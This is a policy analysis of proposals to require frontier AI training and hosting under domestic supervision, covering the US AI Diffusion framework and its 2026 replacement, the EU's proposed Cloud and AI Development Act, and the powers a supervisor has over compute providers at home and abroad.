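# Requiring frontier AI to be trained and hosted under domestic supervision: concentration of risk, relocation and retaliation

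## What would a domestic-supervision requirement ask for, and what risk is it meant to reduce?

A domestic-supervision requirement would let companies train or run the most capable AI systems only with computing providers that the country's own authorities supervise. No country has adopted one in pure form, but the United States has come close with its export controls on AI chips, and the European Union with a proposed law on cloud services. The argument for such a rule is that it would reduce systemic risk, the risk that one failure or misuse spreads widely through the economy or society. Whether it would do so depends on which part of AI work it covers, which companies it admits and which failure it is meant to prevent.

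### Training and hosting

Compute means processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to train and host models. In training, a model learns from a very large body of data by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. The trained weights are in effect a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Hosting means storing that file and running the model for users; running the model is called inference. A compute provider owns or rents out the data centres used for training or hosting.

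Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which need the most compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that both this threshold and the American one of 10²⁶, since revoked, cover the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it.

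Developers can train a model far from the people who will use it. The chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange results and distance slows this down, but the developer can direct the run remotely and move the weights elsewhere afterwards. Developers can therefore look for sites with cheap power and available chips. Remote use of compute is already common. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*.

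Hosting is harder to move than training. Every request travels from the user to the data centre and back, and the delay matters for a voice assistant or a control system. Banks, hospitals and ministries may also face legal limits on where their data can go. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, reviews research on shifting cloud work between regions and reports that delay, data-centre capacity and regulation leave much less room to move it than simple models suggest. Some hosting can be done far from users, because an extra tenth of a second for an ocean crossing makes no difference when a model needs a minute to write a long document. Still, a rule on hosting applies to work that often has to stay near its customers, whereas training can leave the country fairly easily.

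*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for regulating through the provider rather than just regulating the developer. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to monitor, whereas chips are physical objects. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of them, the provider that owns them can shut a user out, and both can measure how much computing took place. Providers can monitor training better than hosting, though, because training involves a few large customers booking long jobs. In hosting, as Ansari notes, requests arrive in great numbers and many are generated by programs.

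### Layers of control

A data centre inside the border is not necessarily under the country's control. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the matter into three questions:

- How much AI compute stands on the country's territory?
- What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
- What is the nationality of the companies that supply the chips?

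A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, the "sovereign" AI cloud that Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom recently joined to build has a German operator but an American chip supplier. Data centres built locally may also belong to foreign companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, and American companies operate 48% of them by investment value.

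Almost every government is in a weak position on chip supply. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A domestic-supervision requirement addresses only territory and ownership, so a government worried about chip supply needs another policy.

### Forms of the requirement

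The requirement comes in three forms, which differ widely. Suppose, for example, that France adopted one of them, and that a French developer now rents compute from Amazon in Virginia.

A **location rule** sets where the data centre must be. Amazon could keep the customer but would have to serve it from machines in France.

An **establishment rule** requires a local company that answers to local authorities. Under a French rule, for example, Amazon would set up a French subsidiary whose managers a French supervisor could question and fine, but the machines could stay in Virginia.

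Under an **ownership rule**, the provider itself must be French or European owned and controlled. Amazon loses the customer to a firm such as the French provider OVHcloud.

Governments can combine these requirements and apply any of them to training, hosting or both. An ownership rule excludes the most companies, and it burdens users as well as foreign providers. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* makes the general point that private infrastructure under a trusted operator can give strong guarantees of control, but requires heavy investment and may not match the largest cloud companies in reach, performance or range of services. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* documents that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI all respond to demand by selling "sovereignty" packages, which promise customers more domestic control over infrastructure,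 data and the running of models.

### Four harms under one name

People use "systemic risk" for at least four different events, and a rule about compute providers bears on each of them differently.

If hospitals, banks and software companies all rely on one hosted model, an outage stops work in all of them at once. A supervisor with authority over the provider can require backup sites, recovery tests and prompt reports of faults. These measures protect against fire, power loss and bad maintenance in the data centre, but not against an error in the model or the developer's own software, because every site running the model would have the same error.

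Preventing model theft depends largely on the provider's locks, staff and access records, so a rule on providers addresses it directly, but only until a copy leaves the building. After that the thief can run the model anywhere. Misuse by a paying customer is harder to address, because the provider knows who rents the chips but may not know what the model is writing. The developer usually sees more. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but he rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A provider rule also misses models with published weights that are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

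A provider rule looks most natural as a way to stop an unsafe training run, because such a run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the provider can cut it off. Even so, a national rule does not reach a dangerous run in another country, whose effects may well cross the border. Some developers also own their data centres, so there is no independent provider to stop the run, and the supervisor has to watch the developer itself. A supervisor who looks only for very large runs could also miss some capabilities, because capability no longer depends on training compute alone. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that computes more when it is used.

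The remaining harm is political, and occurs when a foreign government orders a provider to stop serving a country or to serve it on worse terms. As *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) observes, export controls and sanctions have already shown that outsiders can restrict access to compute. The form of the rule matters more for this harm than for any other. A location rule keeps the building in the country, but a foreign owner's government can still order it to withdraw software, updates and engineers. An establishment rule adds a local company to negotiate with, but its parent remains under the same foreign law. Only an ownership rule removes the provider from that government's reach, and even then the government may be able to stop the sale of replacement chips. If the model is also foreign, the government can order the developer to withdraw it.

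A provider rule could affect all four harms but would not fully prevent any of them. A location rule that helps a supervisor inspect a training run may do very little to protect against a foreign cut-off. An ownership rule that does protect against a cut-off may move users to a provider with fewer backup sites.

### Where the compute is

How much a requirement would change depends on where compute already sits and who owns it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates national shares from customs records and domestic chip production. Its newest figures, from October 2026, are in *Geopolitics of AI*. Its older *AI supercomputers performance share by country* adds up the performance of known clusters. Hawkins and her co-authors counted cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centres. Among nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market,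 they found 132 regions with AI chips, in 33 countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives their count by territory, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives it by the provider's nationality.

| Measure | United States | China | EU or Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | not given | Epoch AI |
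| Performance of AI clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | under 5% | Epoch AI; NDTV for the EU |
| AI cloud regions on the territory | 26 | 22 | 27 | ITPro |
| AI cloud regions worldwide, by provider's nationality | 87 | 39 | 6 | The Decoder |

Europe is weaker than the row on territory suggests. It appears there as an equal because a cloud region counts as one however many chips it holds. The next row shows that European companies in the census run six AI regions worldwide, so American or Chinese companies must run at least 21 of the 27 in the EU. The census leaves out smaller local providers, which may matter in their home markets.

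The Chinese figures are less reliable than the American ones. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their count of Chinese systems as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip). Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

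Ownership is even more concentrated by company. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

These totals cover all AI compute, and frontier developers use only part of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The AI laboratories of Google and Meta, by contrast, belong to companies that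 own very large numbers of AI chips. Under a rule about providers, the supervisor would therefore deal with Google directly but with OpenAI only through a third party.

For the United States, a location or ownership rule would mostly write existing practice into law. The US government has little reason to fear that a foreign government will switch off its providers, but the rule could help it prevent theft and unsafe training. A European government has more reason to fear a cut-off, because most of the large providers on its soil are foreign. A strict ownership rule would also exclude most of the compute that the country's companies now rent.

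### The objections

Critics can argue on three grounds that such a requirement would produce some of the risk it is supposed to remove.

One risk is concentration. If frontier work has to go to a short list of approved providers in one country, a single grid failure, attack or supervisory mistake can affect all of it. Compute is already concentrated. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database hold an estimated 44% of the world's total. Sastry and colleagues list centralisation among the dangers of governing compute, but they mean the concentration of power, which is a separate worry from having machines in too few buildings.

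Developers and providers may also move their training runs, investment or legal seat to a country without the rule. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because grid limits, permitting and political opposition increasingly constrain developers at home, while Gulf states offer them energy and capital. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that keeping AI infrastructure on American soil is neither practical nor expedient given how fast demand is growing, and expects companies to drift towards places where power is cheap and building is easy. However, few places can quickly supply the power, cooling and network connections that a large data centre needs, which makes a threat to leave difficult to carry out.

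Other governments may also retaliate by adopting ownership rules of their own, excluding the first country's providers, or withholding chips and services. According to The Decoder's account of the Oxford census, more than 150 countries have virtually no AI compute for training, so they could not retaliate in kind. They would depend on whichever foreign providers the new rules still allowed to serve them. If a government adopts the requirement because it fears a foreign cut-off, it might provoke one from the countries that can retaliate.

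## Which rules of this kind have been tried or proposed?

The closest any government has come to requiring domestic supervision of frontier AI is a US regulation that officials never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before the administration changed. The framework used American control over advanced chips to influence where companies could train the largest models and store their weights. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published in June 2026, would instead limit which cloud services public bodies may buy for sensitive work.

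### Three groups of countries

Earlier American chip controls had focused on China and a few other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, but waived or eased the requirement depending on the destination and where the buyer was headquartered. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the legal text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

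Eighteen allies could import chips almost freely. They included Britain, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and ten of the EU's 27 members, among them France and Germany but not Poland or Portugal. The buyer's ultimate parent company also had to be based in an allied country, so an Emirati company's data centre in France would not have qualified.

By default, BIS would refuse license applications for China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and for companies based in those countries, wherever they operated.

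All remaining countries, including Brazil, India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, formed a middle group with quotas. BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-group country until the chips licensed to it between 2025 and 2027 reached 790 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in American export law, and would refuse them after that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the White House equated 26.9 million units with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which makes the national quota about 50,000 chips. Washington could double the quota of a government that gave it suitable assurances. Small buyers could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

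### The caps on trusted operators

Fifty thousand chips for a whole country over three years is very little for frontier AI, so a large cloud company that wanted to build in the middle group would have sought a standing authorisation as a trusted data-centre operator. The framework offered two kinds, and which one a company could get depended on where it was headquartered.

Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a "universal" authorisation and then build anywhere outside the embargoed group. The owner of the chips had to certify that it met a long list of security conditions and notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. Chips sent to such an operator did not count against the host country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In exchange, the operator accepted limits on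 how it spread its compute around the world. For an American operator with 1,000,000 identical chips, these limits work out as follows.

| Where the chips are | Limit | Out of 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and its listed allies | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| In any one country outside that group | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

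An operator that used its whole foreign allowance could thus have 500,000 chips abroad. It could put all of them in allied countries such as Norway and Japan, or up to half of them in the middle group. It would need at least four middle-group countries to hold the full 250,000, because three countries at 70,000 chips each could hold only 210,000.

Because the limits were shares of a company's total, a company could expand further abroad if it also expanded at home. An operator that wanted 100,000 chips in Brazil would have needed about 1.43 million in total, at least 714,000 of them in the United States. A fixed quota would instead have become tighter every year as the industry grew.

 

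The 50% floor would probably have changed little for most American operators, because most AI compute was already in the United States. The 7% limit was tighter, and would have kept all but the biggest companies from building even one very large campus in Malaysia or the Emirates. Allied companies did not have to keep a minimum share at home, so a French operator with a million chips could have kept them all in France or put them all in Texas.

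The limits counted a company's chips together with those owned by its parents and subsidiaries. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the limits would have affected them through Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

Companies based in the middle group could apply for a "national" authorisation, one country at a time. Each authorisation capped the company's chips in that country. The cap rose every quarter, from the equivalent of 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS set these caps one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. An Indian or Emirati company could therefore have built a large business hosting models, but by BIS's estimate it could not have trained the most advanced ones.

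### Training and hosting under the framework

The conditions on authorised operators separated training from hosting. Without permission from BIS, an operator could not do any of a controlled model's training outside the United States and the allied countries. It also could not rent out compute for such training to a company based outside those countries. It could fine-tune a finished model (train it further for a particular purpose) elsewhere, as long as this used no more than 25% as many operations as the original training.

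The framework restricted hosting much less than training. Operators could run models for customers in middle-group countries and rent out chips for inference there. They could also store a controlled model's weights in those countries if the facility met the security conditions and had an owner or operator from the United States or an allied country. The framework was therefore a location rule for training, which was permitted only in a bloc of 19 countries, and something closer to an ownership rule for hosting.

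Most of the security conditions were meant to prevent theft. Data centres had to meet the American government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud services, with an outside assessor checking them every year, and operators had to vet staff with unescorted access. Weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. Operators also had to limit how quickly data could leave through each interface. If a thief could extract the full weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a well-defined set of functions, such as answering a user's queries.

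BIS also controlled the weights directly for the first time. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By default, BIS would refuse a licence to send such weights to any company based outside the allied group. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on American-controlled chips, so a Norwegian developer could have needed an American licence to send its own model to Brazil.

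Developers remained free to publish their weights, and a closed model was exempt if its training took less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model. Every strong open release would therefore have raised the threshold, so the control's coverage depended on what developers chose to publish. BIS had little choice about this, since there is not much point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download an equally capable one.

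Even fully enforced, the framework would not have amounted to a domestic-supervision requirement. An American developer could still have trained its best model in Norway or Japan, where American officials could set security conditions but the local government had authority over the data center. BIS also had no role in judging whether a training run was safe. The conditions covered who held the chips, how the weights were protected from theft and which countries could build frontier models, so they would not have stopped an American company from carrying out a reckless training run in Virginia.

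### Withdrawal

The framework was an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before it has considered public comments. It took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025 and had a year to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it.

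Morrison Foerster reported that chip and AI companies had argued from the start that the rule would hold back development, and that EU officials feared for the EU's access to chips. BIS, under its new leadership, gave similar reasons, saying the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

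BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement but published neither for eighteen months. During that time the framework was still formally law, although BIS had said it would not apply it. No company ever had to keep half of its chips in America because of the framework, so there is no evidence of how companies would have responded to the caps.

### The rule that replaced it

BIS formally rescinded the framework in November 2026, in an interim final rule on "remote access" to advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It removed the country groups, the caps, the authorisations for data centres and the control on model weights.

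The new rule deals with a gap in the older controls on China. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting around the limits on physical shipments.

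A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 advanced chips by the White House's earlier conversion. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a licence can also be required after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand begins to rent installed chips to a Chinese developer above the threshold, it needs a licence from BIS, and data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips in Malaysia are far above the threshold, although the rule exempts capacity used only for a qualifying commercial recommender system.

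Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final user has an American parent company and the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in those markets but does not require them to keep any share of their compute in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as requiring a licence, with an exception for approved companies.

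The 2026 rule is therefore further from requiring domestic supervision than the framework was. How it applies depends mainly on who the customer is. An American developer can now train a frontier model in Brazil, if its provider can get the chips there, and can store the weights there without the licence that the abolished control required.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, it now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. That position is hard to reconcile with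 its earlier advice, which a company facing a penalty for past rentals could cite in court.

Earlier in 2026 the administration had also worked on drafts that would have tied large foreign purchases of chips to investment in the United States. Such a condition would draw compute to America. The criteria that National Law Review lists for licences to the five countries are American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. They do not include investment in the United States.

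Congress may change the rules again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and that House leaders of both parties support this. One of the bills under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Like the November rule, the bill targets Chinese access and would not dictate where American developers train.

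### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June in response to Europe's dependence on foreign providers. The proposal reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission fears that Europe could lose access to foreign services, and that foreign law may compel a provider to hand over European data (the American CLOUD Act is the usual example).

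Part of the proposal is about building more. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, with simpler procedures and support for strategic projects. The part that resembles a domestic-supervision requirement is a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, which would work in three steps:

1. A provider has its service assessed against common criteria and recognised at one of the levels.
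2. Each member state assesses which public activities would cause serious harm if data leaked or the service stopped, and decides which level they need.
3. Public bodies buy services at the required level for those activities.

The requirements get stricter with each level. Foreign-owned providers can stay in the market at levels 1 and 2, but their ownership can exclude them from levels 3 and 4. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, an analysis by a British technology trade body, treats the upper two levels as closed to companies under British ownership and control unless the EU grants Britain access. An American company would face the same obstacle, even if it had a data centre in Frankfurt.

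Article 18 of the proposal allows the Commission to admit providers from third countries on certain conditions, and the Commission describes the scheme as open to companies from partner countries that reach the required level. How far the upper levels exclude foreign providers will depend heavily on how the Commission uses this power. If it recognised the United States, the largest providers could return to the market that the ownership test had closed to them, and the scheme would lose much of its protection against a foreign cut-off.

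If a tax authority wanted an AI model to help its staff with taxpayers' files, and the work needed level 3, it would have to use a cloud service recognised at that level. An American developer could still supply the model if it was willing to place a copy of the weights with a qualifying European provider. The developer could train both that model and its successors in Texas.

The proposal falls short of a requirement for frontier AI mainly because its assurance levels bind public buyers and apply to the services they use. The levels place no duty on developers choosing where to train, and they do not depend on how capable a model is. A small translation model that handles classified files would need more protection than a frontier model that writes advertisements. The EU's AI Act does single out the most powerful models but, as the Commission notes, it does not deal with sovereignty.

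### Parliament and Council

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the text, and they have an equal say according to the official summary of the file, the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). By December 2026 they had not reached an agreement. Two members of Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a joint draft report on 11 November. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) stresses that the draft is not Parliament's final view.

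Their largest change would extend the scheme beyond the public sector. Their version of Article 31 would require private companies in highly critical sectors such as energy, transport and health to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4. The duty would apply to individual activities rather than the whole company. A grid operator, for instance, might need a level 3 service for the software that balances the network, but could leave its payroll with Microsoft if it kept the two properly separate.

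This would bring much more AI hosting under the rule, because hospitals and utilities would have to consider where a model runs before relying on it for essential work. The rule would still not apply to training or to most commercial use of frontier models, such as programming or customer service.

The two members also want to give national governments less discretion. The Commission would let each state decide which activities need which level. The members fear that this would lead to "label shopping", with providers seeking out the most lenient country, and propose a common list and assessments by accredited auditors. Their list puts critical health information, social security and tax records at level 3, and classified information, defence and intelligence at level 4. A government could depart from the list only by notifying the Commission and documenting its reasons.

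By contrast, the Council's draft exempts the most sensitive work, defence and national security, from the law altogether. If that exemption is adopted, each government will continue to decide for itself where its armed forces and intelligence services run their models.

The draft report is somewhat less strict on foreign providers than the Commission. It would allow EU residents, not only citizens, to carry out the operations concerned, and would loosen the requirements to keep technical data about how a service runs inside the EU. But it is strict about timing, and recommends that organisations leave non-compliant services within six months.

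techUK objects that this would create far more demand for European services than European providers can meet. Its members stand to lose business, so it is hardly a neutral judge, but the Commission's own figures point the same way. Providers with 15% of the market would have to take on many of the most critical workloads in Europe, and the planned tripling of capacity would take at least five years. Opinion divides roughly along the border. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds support among several EU organisations, while the critics who call the proposal discriminatory are mostly from outside.

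### France, Canada and China

France already has an ownership rule for sensitive public data through SecNumCloud, a security label that its cybersecurity agency awards to cloud services. Since 2022 the label has required providers to have their seat in the EU and keep customers' data there, and it limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% of the company each and 39% together. Canada's proposal to buy sovereign cloud services for its government would also work through public purchasing.

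China's restrictions go further because they also cover services to private customers. A foreign cloud company generally cannot hold the necessary licence and has to work through a Chinese operator, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Since 2024 the government has allowed full foreign ownership of data-centre businesses in a few pilot areas.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Main test | Can developers train abroad? |
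|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Framework for AI Diffusion | rescinded, never enforced | chip exporters and authorised operators | location and headquarters | yes, in allied countries |
| US remote access rule | in force | chip suppliers and data centres abroad | customer's headquarters | yes |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | proposed | public buyers | ownership, at levels 3 and 4 | yes |
| France's SecNumCloud | in force | providers that want the label | location and ownership | yes |
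| Canada's sovereign cloud procurement | proposed | the government as buyer | conditions of purchase | yes |
| China's limits on foreign clouds | in force | foreign providers in China | local licensed operator | yes, as ByteDance does |

Almost every entry in the last column is the same because most of these governments were trying to control something other than training. The European, French and Canadian measures protect public data and services, and China's licensing decides who may sell cloud services inside the country. Only the American framework was designed to keep frontier training within a chosen group of countries, and it relied on export law, which covers chips and weights that leave the country. To make its own developers train at home under its supervision, a government would need a law that applies directly to the developers or their providers.

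## What can a supervisor do with a provider at home that it cannot do with one abroad?

Suppose France passed such a law, and its supervisor hears that a developer has used much more compute on a training run than its permit allows. If the machines are in northern France and belong to OVHcloud, the supervisor can order the company to stop the run, send inspectors to the building the same day and copy the usage records before anyone deletes them. If they are in Virginia and belong to Amazon, French officials have no right to enter the building. They can write to Amazon's French subsidiary, which may not control the machines, or ask the American authorities for help, which can take months. By then the developer may have finished the run and moved the weights elsewhere.

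Speed is the best argument for requiring a domestic provider. Another is that the French supervisor would not need the agreement of the American authorities, who might have their own reasons to let the run finish, for instance if the developer supplies their armed forces. The supervisor could also prepare for trouble by visiting the site, getting to know the engineers and rehearsing a shutdown.

### Site, company or contract

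International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. But the state's officials need another country's consent to search or seize anything there. Some of a supervisor's powers therefore depend on where the data centre is, and others on whether the provider has a company, staff or money within the supervisor's jurisdiction.

| Power | What the supervisor needs | If the machines are abroad |
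|---|---|---|
| Inspect | the site | the host government must consent, or the provider must have agreed to visits by contract |
| Demand records | the company | a provider with a domestic presence must hand over what it controls |
| Verify customers | the company, or a contract | the provider can do the checks anywhere |
| Order a halt | the company or the site | the provider can obey remotely, unless the host government forbids it |
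| Seize machines or data | the site | the host country's courts and police must act |
| Punish | the company's assets or managers | a domestic subsidiary can be fined; otherwise a foreign court must help |

Inspection matters most when a supervisor has reason to distrust a provider's records. An inspector can count the chips, compare the electricity bill with the reported workload and question engineers separately. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer and a provider that belong to one firm, or have close financial ties, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest direct inspections and a whistleblower scheme for such cases.

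A supervisor can order a halt even when the data centre is in another country. Large providers manage their data centres over the network, so OVHcloud's head office could stop a job in one of its Canadian data centres if a French supervisor told it to. If a foreign provider refuses to obey, a supervisor with the data centre in its own country can still have the electricity cut off, although this would also stop every other customer in the building. Seizing the machines is similarly crude and would not affect a copy of the weights in another country.

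A contract can apply anywhere, but it depends on the provider's willingness to enforce it. In 2025 Microsoft reviewed whether Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft used its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and said it did not open the ministry's files. According to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, it then blocked Israeli military units from using its technology. A provider can therefore enforce its terms abroad without reading a customer's files, but Microsoft itself decided to investigate and chose the remedy. A supervisor with only a contract must persuade the provider to act or go to court, often in a foreign country.

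### What the provider can see and stop

These powers help little if the provider cannot tell what its customers are doing. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They compare providers with banks and airlines, which already check customers and refuse service on a government's behalf.

Providers already do some of this well. They guard the building, the hardware and the network. Heim and colleagues consider this enough, if the developer also protects its own systems, to stop opportunistic attackers but not well-funded experts. Providers also keep usage records for billing and can cut off an account at once.

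Verification is harder. A provider can check a large customer's identity, and it can probably use data on hardware use to distinguish a large training run from large-scale inference and estimate how many operations each took. Without seeing the developer's code and data, it cannot check which data the developer trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, and it cannot identify and stop one dangerous model without stopping the customer's other jobs. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected hardware to let a customer prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, will eventually make such checks possible. Until then, a provider could tell the supervisor that a training run was too large, but not that the resulting model was dangerous.

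A developer could also try to hide a large run. It could use unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient code to make training look like something else, but wasted computing is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. Or it could split the run among providers. If the reporting threshold were 10²⁶ operations and the next generation of models needed more than 10²⁷, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, and few companies have that much capacity to rent.

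Bringing every provider under one supervisor would nevertheless help most when a customer splits a large job among several of them. Each provider would see only a modest part, and competitors are reluctant to share customer data, partly because they fear breaking antitrust law. A supervisor with every provider's records could add the pieces together.

Having the provider at home does not by itself give the supervisor any of these powers. Even a country that hosted every frontier data centre might still need a new law before anyone could lawfully shut one down. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the American government had proposed rules that would let it restrict foreign customers who repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. But it had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run because the model might be misused later, and the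 proposed rules did not cover domestic developers.

### Claiming jurisdiction and having control

A home government can give orders to its companies abroad, so a good deal of foreign compute may already be within its reach. Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool a standard question about each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand. The resulting catalogue covers 775 projects in 123 countries, some of them still only planned. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a stand-in for compute.

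They then recorded the nationality of each operator, meaning the company that ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. The operator does not always own the data centre, but it is usually better able than the owner to carry out an order.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
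| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The projects run by American companies are larger on average, since they make up 18% of projects but 48% of investment. Richardson and colleagues combine that 48% with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of world capacity is inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

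I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because it combines one firm's measure of capacity with another group's measure of investment, and public information on China is poor. The largest gap in the data is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about three quarters of the investment. Richardson and colleagues also put foreign operators' share at 53%, but this seems to include Chinese companies' data centres in China. Without those, it would be about 49%.

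A country can also claim jurisdiction over a data centre without being able to control it. The host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim authority over the same one. Richardson and colleagues note that whether a claim has any effect depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. If France ordered Microsoft to keep a French data centre running and the United States ordered the parent company to shut it down, Microsoft would have to break one country's law.

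Even without a foreign order, the host country may have little practical control. Stark and Wilkie point out in *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) that a local data centre may still depend on administrators, encryption keys, activity logs and technical support in other countries. Inspectors could enter the building but be unable to read or operate the machines. Stark and Wilkie both have ties to Accenture, a consultancy with business in this area, but the point does not depend on their proposed remedy. To use its powers in an emergency, a supervisor needs local staff with the authority and the keys to carry out its orders.

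### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

American law already lets investigators demand records from an American company wherever it stores them, which is one of the powers in the table. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which extended such warrants to data stored abroad.

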